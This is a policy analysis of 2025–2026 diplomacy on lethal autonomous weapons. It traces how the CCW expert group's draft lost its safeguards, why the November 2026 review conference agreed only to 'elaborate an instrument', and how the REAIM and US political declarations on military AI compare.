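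Many governments had meanwhile converged on what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that campaigners for a treaty also like this approach.

A drone that kept learning after launch, so that nobody could predict its targets, would be prohibited. A loitering munition like the Harpy would normally be legal but regulated. An army could use one against air-defence radars if it limited the search area, flight time and number of attacks, and could deactivate the weapon in time.

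Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the same weapon could be lawful in one use and prohibited in another. The draft prohibited weapons that are incapable of lawful use, and also any particular use whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. A Harpy that is lawful over a desert might therefore be unlawful over a city, where it would dive on a radar regardless of how many people lived next to it.

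But the law of war already forbids all of this. The ICRC wanted the text to do more than restate that law, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations, since it might attack civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would get hold of the weapons.

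The ICRC's other addition would have restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. Other objects are lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. In the ICRC's example, an army borrows a civilian bus to move troops. A weapon with a target profile for that bus could easily strike it after the army had returned it to carrying civilians, whereas a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object while the weapon is in flight.

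Neither addition follows automatically from existing law. A military lawyer could argue that enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and that a weapon watching an empty stretch of fortified border might lawfully attack them. The ICRC leaves some room for this argument because it refers to a significant risk, not a certainty. The dispute is over whether to ban a whole class of weapons because most uses would be dangerous, or to judge each use separately. The group's text takes the second approach.

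### The rolling text

The group had thirty days of formal meetings over three years and did most of its work on a "rolling text", a single draft that the chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced at the second session of 2024 and revised as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists full versions from November 2024 and May 2025, with partial revisions in between. The next version was dated 18 December 2025. Another, dated 5 June 2026, became the core of the draft final report that the UN circulated on 7 July, according to the opening transcript of the last session in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

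The definition needed much redrafting. In September 2025 alone, the chair issued new wording or notes on it on three successive days. The December draft closed two possible loopholes. A weapon would still count as autonomous even if a person had set the parameters of its targets, or if an army could use it merely to damage objects.

Article 36, a British organisation that specialises in weapons law, called phrases like "context-appropriate human judgement and control" an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific rules to give it substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The December draft already contained some of those rules. It required a human to assess the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations, and required those responsible for the weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects. It also repeated the 2023 report's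 limits on targets, duration and area.

One of these limits, the one relevant to the ICRC's bus problem, weakened over successive versions of the text. According to the ICRC's working paper, earlier versions restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The December version referred to "military objects", which is less clear because it isn't a standard term in the law of war. The restriction was gone by July 2026, two months before the final session.

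Other parts of the text became stronger. The July draft required a weapon's functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and its operation to be traceable and explainable. The earlier December version contained none of these four words. Roughly, a weapon is predictable if its users can tell in advance how it will behave, and reliable if it keeps behaving that way. It is traceable if investigators can reconstruct what it did, and explainable if a person can understand why it did it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had argued in March that an operator cannot properly understand a weapon that lacks these qualities.

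On accountability, the December draft started from the principle that responsibility stays with states and individuals. A state should provide understandable controls and train its personnel. It "must" also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have violated the law of war, but no outside body would have investigated them.

### The last week

When the final session opened on 31 August 2026, in den Bosch told delegates that they had the room for only thirty more hours. On the morning of 3 September, he circulated a revised draft and explained the changes in open session.

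The largest deletion was a paragraph in the December version that said states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, in den Bosch explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia would have liked the text to address the risk that recipients might pass the weapons on.

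In den Bosch also shortened a paragraph on accountability so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. He kept the one on predictability and reliability, although some delegations had objected that its terms were not agreed in the law of war and had no shared interpretation. Many others considered the paragraph very important, so he added clarifications instead of deleting it.

Most of the governments that spoke next could accept the draft. Switzerland called it a possible "landing zone" but warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Russia welcomed it as a step in the right direction but said it still needed work. The United States was satisfied with the structure of prohibitions and regulations, but not yet with how the draft described the law. The chair sent the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening.

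By Friday, American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. That evening, in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially staying on the same day. The UN therefore dates the report to 4 September, although delegates adopted it in the early hours of 5 September.

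Three weeks later the Washington Post published an account of the closed talks, based on documents and three people familiar with them. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises it. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. They removed a provision on ethical considerations and the requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack.

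The US and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many people as other delegations. The changes came so fast that smaller delegations were "left dizzied", according to the Post, quoted in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). A source told the Post that it was "a death of a thousand cuts", according to Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026).

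### Does the adopted report match the Post's account?

The account is right about predictability, reliability and ethics. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), published on 7 September, well before the Post's article, lists what was dropped from the final report, including references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Panama also regretted the loss of ethical considerations. Austria complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had brought partly fundamental changes "at last minute".

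The Post's claim that a requirement for human review was deleted is less certain. Human Rights Watch does not list such a deletion, and the December draft did not require a person to check every target. Such a rule would also fit poorly with the report's definition, because a weapon that waits for a person to check each target does not really select and engage targets without intervention. The closest wording in December required a human to assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, and the Post may have been describing that clause or a later version of it. The clause was much weaker than a requirement to review every target, but losing it would still matter, and Panama did say that some practical guidance on human control was missing.

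Under the adopted report, human control and judgement are still necessary for complying with the law, but the word order may have changed. The December draft called for "human judgement and control", whereas the American and Turkish delegates referred in September to "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" may apply only to the judgement, which would make it easier to argue that software can exercise some of the control. Italy's delegate said that the control can be direct or indirect, but France understood the report to reaffirm that humans exercise control over these weapons.

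| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Use prohibited | Use prohibited |
| Making or transferring such weapons | States "shall refrain" | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | Required in July 2026 | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard required | Removed |
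| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Significant changes by the weapon to its own mission | Only with human intervention | Absent, according to France |
| New legal review after a modification | States should ensure one | Absent, according to France |
| Only targets that are military by nature | In some versions of the rolling text | Dropped before July 2026 |

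The limits on changes to the mission seem to have been deleted late. On 4 September, hours before the adoption, Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph on mission parameters, according to the United Nations transcript. It understood the paragraph to allow functions that a person had authorised in advance. A week later, France said that limits on such changes were missing from the adopted text. The limits on duration and area are harder to trace. They probably survive in some form, because Human Rights Watch does not list them among the losses and Italy said that the report still contains measures to put human control into practice.

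Human Rights Watch also objects that the final text narrows its scope from international law as a whole to the law of war. The chair's summary was slightly broader. According to the United Nations transcript, he told the preparatory meeting that control and human judgement are meant to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase that also appears in the CCW's preamble. A lawyer could argue that this phrase includes the right to life, which continues to apply in war, but it would help little against a police force that used an autonomous weapon in peacetime.

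### Why did the United States and Russia want the changes?

Neither government has publicly explained each deletion, and neither the State Department nor the Russian Foreign Ministry answered the Post's questions. Their statements in the meetings give a general idea of their reasons.

The American delegate called the remaining work "a technical exercise". He said the text should state legal principles accurately and make clear what was not law. He noted that the states in the room were parties to different treaties and held different legal views. After the adoption, the United States said the group had run out of time on some questions, such as when to review a modified weapon.

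The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, but no treaty requires weapons to be explainable. A crew that knows from thousands of tests that its missile-defence gun works may not need to know why the software classified a particular radar echo as a missile. If the report had presented explainability as a legal duty, governments could have accused each other of breaking a rule they had never accepted.

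But that argument is a better reason to relabel the requirement than to delete it. The December draft had already put its measures on testing and training in a section on what states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". Predictability and reliability could have gone there without misstating the law. Under the Pentagon's own ethical principles for AI, its systems should also be traceable and reliable, and the Post noted that the deleted clauses resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The United States seems to have objected less to the qualities themselves than to an international text that would let other governments judge whether American weapons had them.

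Russia's delegate was more direct, telling the preparatory meeting that the law of war already applies in full and that he saw no convincing arguments for more restrictions or prohibitions. He added that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce the harm from the use of force. Russia also thinks each state should choose its own form of human control, so almost any detailed measure in the text would have gone too far for it.

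The two governments were not solely responsible for the outcome. The chair himself removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, in public, because he could find no verb that everyone would accept. Any other delegation could have blocked the final text, but none did. Several evidently preferred a weak report to none. Austria considered the result well below its expectations but called it a solid basis for further work.

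### What the text would require of a state

The group only recommended that the November review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue, and its report requires nothing of states.

If the parties turned the text into a binding protocol unchanged, a state that joined could not use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, or one whose effects the state could not anticipate and limit as that law requires. It would have to keep enough control and human judgement over its weapons to comply with that law, and review new weapons as far as its existing obligations require. It would also have to ensure that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what it is likely to do. People and states would remain responsible for the results.

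Most states would have little to change, because parties to Additional Protocol I already have nearly all of these duties. The new protocol might add slightly more for countries outside Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, Israel and Türkiye, because they would accept in a treaty that complying with the law requires control and human judgement. Türkiye tried to prevent even that by putting on record, before the adoption, that these words set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control.

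The deleted provisions would make the most difference before a war. Without them, a state could build, stockpile and export autonomous weapons, even ones it could never lawfully use, unless a rule outside the protocol stopped it. The protocol would therefore do almost nothing to limit proliferation. In battle, the state could let a weapon choose its own targets, including people, as long as the attack complied with the law of war.

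Removing the word "predictable" would not make an unpredictable weapon lawful, because an army cannot limit effects it cannot foresee. But the army would lose a standard to test against. For the drone whose retrained model mistook 4% of civilian vans for rocket launchers, the protocol would give the army's lawyers no maximum error rate and, if France's reading is right, would not require them to repeat the review after the retraining. They would have to decide for themselves whether 4% was acceptable. The chair's summary of the report describes no inspections that would let another government check their decision.

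## Why did the November 2026 conference not open treaty negotiations?

In its September report, the expert group left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to early on 21 November. Most governments wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Russia and the United States opposed this, and under the consensus rule either could block it alone. The conference instead instructed the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be binding.

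### Two proposals for a protocol

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that an expert group negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft to the parties' annual meeting that year. Under the proposal, which listed no prohibitions, the negotiators would build on the September elements, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold's newsletter has the most detailed public account of the conference, but it is not neutral, because it belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome.

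Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee responsible for the mandate, proposed a slower version on 23 October. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that it provided for fifteen negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline. It called any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources" and said states should reject it. Belgium warned that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, whose parties had not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

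### The dispute over the agenda

Before the conference could discuss either proposal, Russia objected to the procedure. The EU is not a party to the CCW, but it has spoken at meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its time to condemn the war against Ukraine. On 12 and 13 November, the parties held two annual meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war. Russia would accept the agenda only if observers spoke in a single segment at the end of the day, in a "non-politicised manner", and if the segment stopped when any party complained.

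Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected, so it did not side with Russia on everything. Both meetings ended without an agenda, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026).

Russia then blocked the Review Conference's agenda on its opening day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. By Tuesday, Pakistan was telling delegates that the convention's credibility depended on one decision they faced.

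### How the mandate changed

The drafting took place in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording from one version to the next.

| Date | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
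| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

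On Thursday evening the competing words were still in square brackets. Friday's term, "framework protocol", confused people because the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. The experts' task had also narrowed by then. One version would have had them mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary".

The pro-treaty governments gave up a guaranteed protocol during Friday night to win over Russia and the United States. After that, Løvold reports objections only from Russia. It reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the head of its delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected that the delegation was claiming to lack authority so that others would make all the concessions, but nobody outside it can check whether the claim was true.

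American responsibility is harder to establish. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that lists the United States among the opponents of a mandate for binding rules, and JURIST reports that the country preferred voluntary norms. The United States therefore probably helped to remove the protocol, while Russia seems to be responsible for the last two changes.

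### What the new wording means

The loss of "protocol" probably matters more than the loss of "negotiate", because the UN often uses "elaborate" to mean writing a treaty. In 2019, the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished convention in 2024. But a mandate to "elaborate" does not guarantee a treaty. Under the CCW's own 2021 mandate, quoted in United Nations (2022), the expert group was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and no treaty followed.

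A mandate that leaves the legal form open can still lead to a treaty. In 2002 the CCW's parties told an expert group to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, without specifying that it would be binding, and they adopted a binding protocol a year later. No military power objected in the end. On autonomous weapons, two military powers have said they don't want a binding text, so the governments that want one will have to win the argument about legal form again in 2028.

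The experts have two years in which, according to JURIST, they must draft the substantive provisions and then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any party can delay a session by refusing its agenda, as Russia did in November. A party can also reject the text or the recommendation, and even if the experts agree, it can object when the parties meet to adopt the result. India and Türkiye have the same power to block as Russia and the United States.

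The consensus rule also applies to Austria and Brazil. If the majority concludes in 2028 that a voluntary code would be worse than nothing, any one of its members can block the code. A threat to do so is not very credible, because in November none of them refused a mandate that the main campaign group had asked them to reject.

### What each side wants

The seven sponsors argue that weapons are developing faster than the rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Their best argument for a treaty is that under a common rule each army knows what its rivals have promised, whereas national policies can differ and change without notice.

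The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both welcomed the seven states' proposal. Stop Killer Robots objects to the delay particularly because weapons that target people, which it most wants to ban, remain unregulated in the meantime. The campaign can cite reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine, although outside observers can rarely establish whether a drone chose its own target.

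The United States argues that autonomy can make weapons safer for civilians. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it cited munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves if they do not find their target. It also argued that machines could identify targets more accurately than a frightened soldier, and that an army able to risk a robot instead of a soldier can wait before returning fire. If so, a badly drafted ban could lead to more deaths. This is a serious argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but a much weaker one against the two-tier approach, under which an army could keep a munition that deactivates itself.

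Israel, which makes the Harpy, also says that existing law is adequate and that autonomy can improve precision. Russia opposes new restrictions on principle. At the conference it cited its 2024 working paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and proceed by consensus.

India's concern is partly about inequality. Its diplomats said early in the talks that controls should not widen the technology gap between states, and India has since called a binding treaty premature. A country that is still developing these weapons has reason to worry that rules written now would favour states that already have them. The seven sponsors could answer that waiting until every state has caught up would leave far more weapons to give up.

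China is harder to place because it has said that it supports a ban, but on an extremely narrow category of weapon. Its 2018 position paper listed five characteristics:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the whole of its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

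Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five characteristics. The Harpy lacks at least the last two, because it attacks only radars that match its library and does not learn. A ban limited to weapons with all five would leave China free to build almost anything that engineers are now working on. Such a ban would draw a clear line, though, and it might win the support of states that would never give up their missile defences. China also did not block the much broader description of autonomous weapons in the September 2026 report, but accepting that description does not mean accepting limits on the weapons it covers.

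### Is the existing law of war enough?

The dispute in Geneva is over whether an army can tell from the general rules of the law of war what to do with a machine that picks its own targets. Nobody there seriously disputed that the law applies to autonomous weapons. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that it covers all weapons, including future ones.

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that its rules are deliberately neutral about technology. They forbid an army to use a weapon it cannot direct at military targets, whether the fault is in a bent fin or a neural network. Specific rules become outdated, and a list of forbidden features might tempt a state to argue that anything not on the list is lawful. A treaty would also bind only the states that joined it, whereas the customary rules on distinction and proportionality already bind everyone.

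According to JURIST, most governments at the conference replied that the law was not written with automated targeting in mind. This is not a strong argument by itself, since the law was not written with guided missiles in mind either. A stronger argument is that lawyers who accept the same rules disagree about what they require, as the ICRC and Sari do over who must check the target. The general rules do not settle that disagreement or set how often a drone may mistake a van for a rocket launcher.

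The CCW's history supports having specific rules. The law of war had long banned weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but this did not settle whether an army could deliberately blind enemy soldiers with a laser. US Army lawyers concluded in 1988 that anti-personnel lasers were lawful. In 1995 the parties settled the question by adopting a protocol against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, which the United States later joined.

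Existing law therefore seems sufficient for the worst weapons but not for the disputed ones. It already forbids a drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. It is unclear on a drone that guards an empty stretch of border and fires on anyone who crosses. The ICRC would ban such a drone, while the United States would judge it by the circumstances. But a treaty would help only if it settled such cases, and most of the September text restates general duties.

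The dispute also explains why delegates argued over "codify" and "where necessary". If a treaty codified existing law, other governments could cite it even against a state that never joined, and any new rules would add duties for states that did join. A government that wants to keep its freedom has reason to resist both, and to insist, as the United States did in September, on great precision about what is and isn't law.

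### How the world has voted

The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, includes every member of the Assembly. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 and has passed another each year since. Italian campaigners quoted by Atlas of Wars called the 2023 vote a major step forward.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against | Main request |
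|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | That the CCW finish its elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

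The full Assembly confirmed the first three resolutions by 152 votes to 4, 166 to 3 and 164 to 6. Support has hardly changed in four years, although the resolutions have become more demanding. Only Russia and Belarus have opposed all four. The United States voted for the first and joined the opponents in 2025, which was a greater loss to the majority than a single vote. India has not voted against a resolution since 2023, and China has never opposed one.

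The 163 states that voted for the October 2026 resolution do not necessarily all want a treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument", the same noncommittal word that the conference adopted three weeks later. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states worldwide in favour of a binding instrument and, as *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports, only about a dozen against. At the Review Conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. "Open to" is a broad category, but even a somewhat smaller number would have been a clear majority of the CCW's 128 parties. If all 98 were parties and voted yes, they would have exceeded the 86 needed for a two-thirds majority.

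### Why consensus produces a different result

Under the convention, states must adopt new protocols "in the same manner as" the convention itself, which they adopted in 1980 without a vote. The parties also decide on mandates, reports and even agendas without a vote. Many other international bodies allow a vote when talks get stuck, but, as Løvold points out, the CCW does not. Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus there "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement".

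With so many parties, even rare objections are enough to stop most proposals. If each of the 128 parties had only a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. Real objections are not independent, because a government can leave it to another to object. Israel, for example, did not need to hold out at three in the morning while Russia was doing so.

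The rule also favours the states that mind failure least. The expert group had completed its three-year mandate, so without a new decision the talks would have stopped. Russia could accept that because it wanted no new rules. The pro-treaty governments had spent more than a decade on the talks and wanted them to continue, so they preferred each weaker draft to no agreement. This probably explains why they made nearly all the concessions.

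There is still a reasonable case for consensus. The states that voted against the 2026 resolution include some of the most important makers and users of these weapons, whereas many of the 163 supporters have none and would give up nothing. Rules made without the main military powers may not affect them. If Altmann is right that armies adopt autonomous weapons for fear of falling behind, such rules may not restrain even the states that join them for very long. In 2025 the American delegation said the expert group needed both quality and consensus, according to Reaching Critical Will. When consensus works, as it did on blinding lasers, it produces a rule that major powers have already accepted.

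But consensus only ensures that the powers agree to the text. If they agree because it asks nothing of them, it restrains them no more than a treaty they never joined. The veto is also odd in a convention whose parties may decline any new protocol. Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. That they blocked it suggests they expected a protocol to cause them some trouble anyway, perhaps through allies that joined it or through its influence on customary law. (Whether a treaty can restrain states outside it is a separate question.)

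### A step forward or an empty agreement?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might be seen as falling short. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

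The Swiss view has some merit. The earlier mandates called only for measures and then for elements, while the new one calls for the instrument itself, with a target date. Thöni could also argue, apparently correctly, that he had no better text that Russia would have accepted.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the conference's outcome "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called it a "damp squib". The ICRC (2026) was more restrained, regretting that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

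The critics have the stronger case. The wording has advanced since 2023, but the disagreement that prevented a treaty mandate remains, and the experts have no new way to resolve it. "Empty" is also a fair description of the mandate, since the negotiators removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from it. Even if everything went well, the protocol would arrive late. The protocol on explosive remnants of war entered into force three years after its adoption, and at that pace one adopted at the end of 2028 would bind its first parties at the end of 2031.

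## What have states promised about military AI outside treaties?

Political commitments need no ratification, so governments can make them much faster than they can make a protocol. Since 2023, governments have endorsed several on military AI. These commitments cover decision-support systems as well as weapons, and some include safeguards that negotiators removed from the CCW text in September 2026.

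### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where officials meet companies, academics and campaigners. Each of the three summits so far has produced a political commitment.

About 2,000 people attended the REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023 (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). Its outcome was a 25-paragraph "Call to Action" (REAIM, 2023), which contains neither the word "weapon" nor the word "autonomous". Its endorsers mostly "recognise", "invite" and "encourage". Their firmest promise is that they "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions. They also recognise that an army that is slow to adopt AI may end up at a disadvantage, which is closer to an argument for racing than a limit on it. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by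 the REAIM Summit* (2023) counts 57 states that agreed to the text, including China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

The Seoul summit of September 2024 ended with a "Blueprint for Action", which 61 states supported, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China did not support it. The blueprint, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), addresses much more dangerous subjects than the text from The Hague, including AI-enabled weapons, the risk of an arms race and human control of nuclear weapons, but its duties are no heavier. The word "commit" introduces three of its twenty points, each of which promises only more discussion or cooperation.

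Spain hosted the next REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026. The summit's "Pathways to Action" are more practical and include training people before they use a system, testing the system for defined uses, conducting legal reviews and keeping audit trails.

Fewer governments endorsed this. Of the 85 that attended, 35 signed on the day, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The total had reached 40 by late February, when RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) appeared. The official list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is undated and now has 45 names. They include Ukraine, Türkiye, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

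The practical A Coruña document also deals less with an arms race. In Seoul, governments named an arms race as a risk and stressed the need to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. The A Coruña text includes neither point, and it mentions terrorist groups only as people who might tamper with data. It expressly builds on the earlier texts, so nobody has formally withdrawn anything, but the summits' only clause on keeping such systems from others has had no follow-up.

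### The American declaration

The United States announced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy during the summit in The Hague, and released a revised version that November. Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce the revised text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration.

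The declaration's ten measures all set out what states "should" do. For example, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, and personnel should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration then says that endorsing states "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation". No REAIM text contains a promise as firm as these.

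Support for the declaration grew quickly. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported that 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, and that the State Department announced later that month that 47 had. By March 2024 there were 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Participants from 60 countries attended the inaugural meeting in Washington, where the endorsing states planned three working groups.

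The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The declaration has no expiry date, and the other endorsers are free to continue without the United States. It is unclear whether the United States still considers itself committed.

| Commitment | States | Typical wording | Nuclear weapons | Keeping military AI from others |
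|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57, including the United States and China | "recognise", "invite" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 54 by March 2024, led by the United States | States "should"; endorsers "will implement" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61, including the United States but not China | "affirm", "stress", "commit" to talks | Human control and involvement | Measures against "irresponsible actors" |
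| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, later 45, without either | "invite" others to "ensure", "consider", "encourage" | Nothing | Only protection of data |

### When would an endorser break its word?

In A Coruña, governments decided only to "invite all stakeholders", themselves included, to conduct legal reviews and keep audit trails. They would build confidence with other states "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", and share information about their oversight "where consistent with national security", so a government that did none of this would not break a promise.

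Suppose the drone whose retrained model mistakes 4% of civilian vans for rocket launchers, up from 2%, belongs to the army of a country that has endorsed all four texts. In The Hague the government stressed the importance of "appropriate safeguards", and in Seoul it acknowledged that safeguards need to make AI reliable, but neither text sets an acceptable error rate. The A Coruña text invites states to "consider" risk assessments and to update them regularly. If officials considered an assessment and decided against one, it would be hard to call that a breach.

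Only the Political Declaration clearly covers the case. It says states should test a system's safety and effectiveness across its whole life and, if the system updates continuously, ensure that its critical safety features have not degraded. An army that retrained the drone and sent it into battle without repeating the tests would not meet this standard. The September 2026 text in Geneva apparently has no comparable requirement.

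But outsiders would probably never learn about the missing tests. Under paragraph F, "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit a system's data and documentation. Steene and Jenks explain that the drafters did not mean to suggest that anyone outside a country's defence establishment should be able to do so.

Even a bad strike would not settle whether a state had followed the declaration. Wan and colleagues believe that people at Minab effectively deferred to the Maven software. Paragraph G of the declaration calls this "automation bias", and under the declaration, endorsing states should train their personnel to mitigate it. To show that the United States had not done so, a critic would need to know what training the operators received, and the declaration gives other governments no right to ask.

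Endorsers of the Political Declaration promised to publish "appropriate" information about how they implement its measures, and this is the easiest promise to check. An endorser that has published nothing has broken it, and anyone can find that out. If an endorser has published two vague pages, whether it has kept the promise depends on what counts as "appropriate".

Some of the language is nonetheless stronger than the CCW text. In Seoul, the United States agreed that relevant personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what an AI system produces. Two years later, its diplomats helped remove traceability and explainability from the CCW report. The legal status of the two texts probably played a part, because American diplomats in Geneva were worried about presenting good practice as law, and the Seoul text was clearly not law. The change of administration between the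 two texts may also have contributed.

### Why the United States and China stayed out in 2026

Neither government seems to have given a detailed public reason for rejecting the A Coruña text. But three months earlier, the United States had explained its vote against a UN resolution on military AI. It argued that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). According to Just Security, it also objected that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

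The White House had raised similar objections in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the plan's complaint that too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome" regulations or cultural agendas at odds with American values. These objections don't fit the A Coruña text very well, because it creates no regime and regulates nobody. They make more sense if officials were worried about what such texts might lead to.

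According to Just Security, China rejected the earlier Seoul text mainly because of its wording on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons, so in 2026 China must have had some other reason for not joining, or no strong reason to join.

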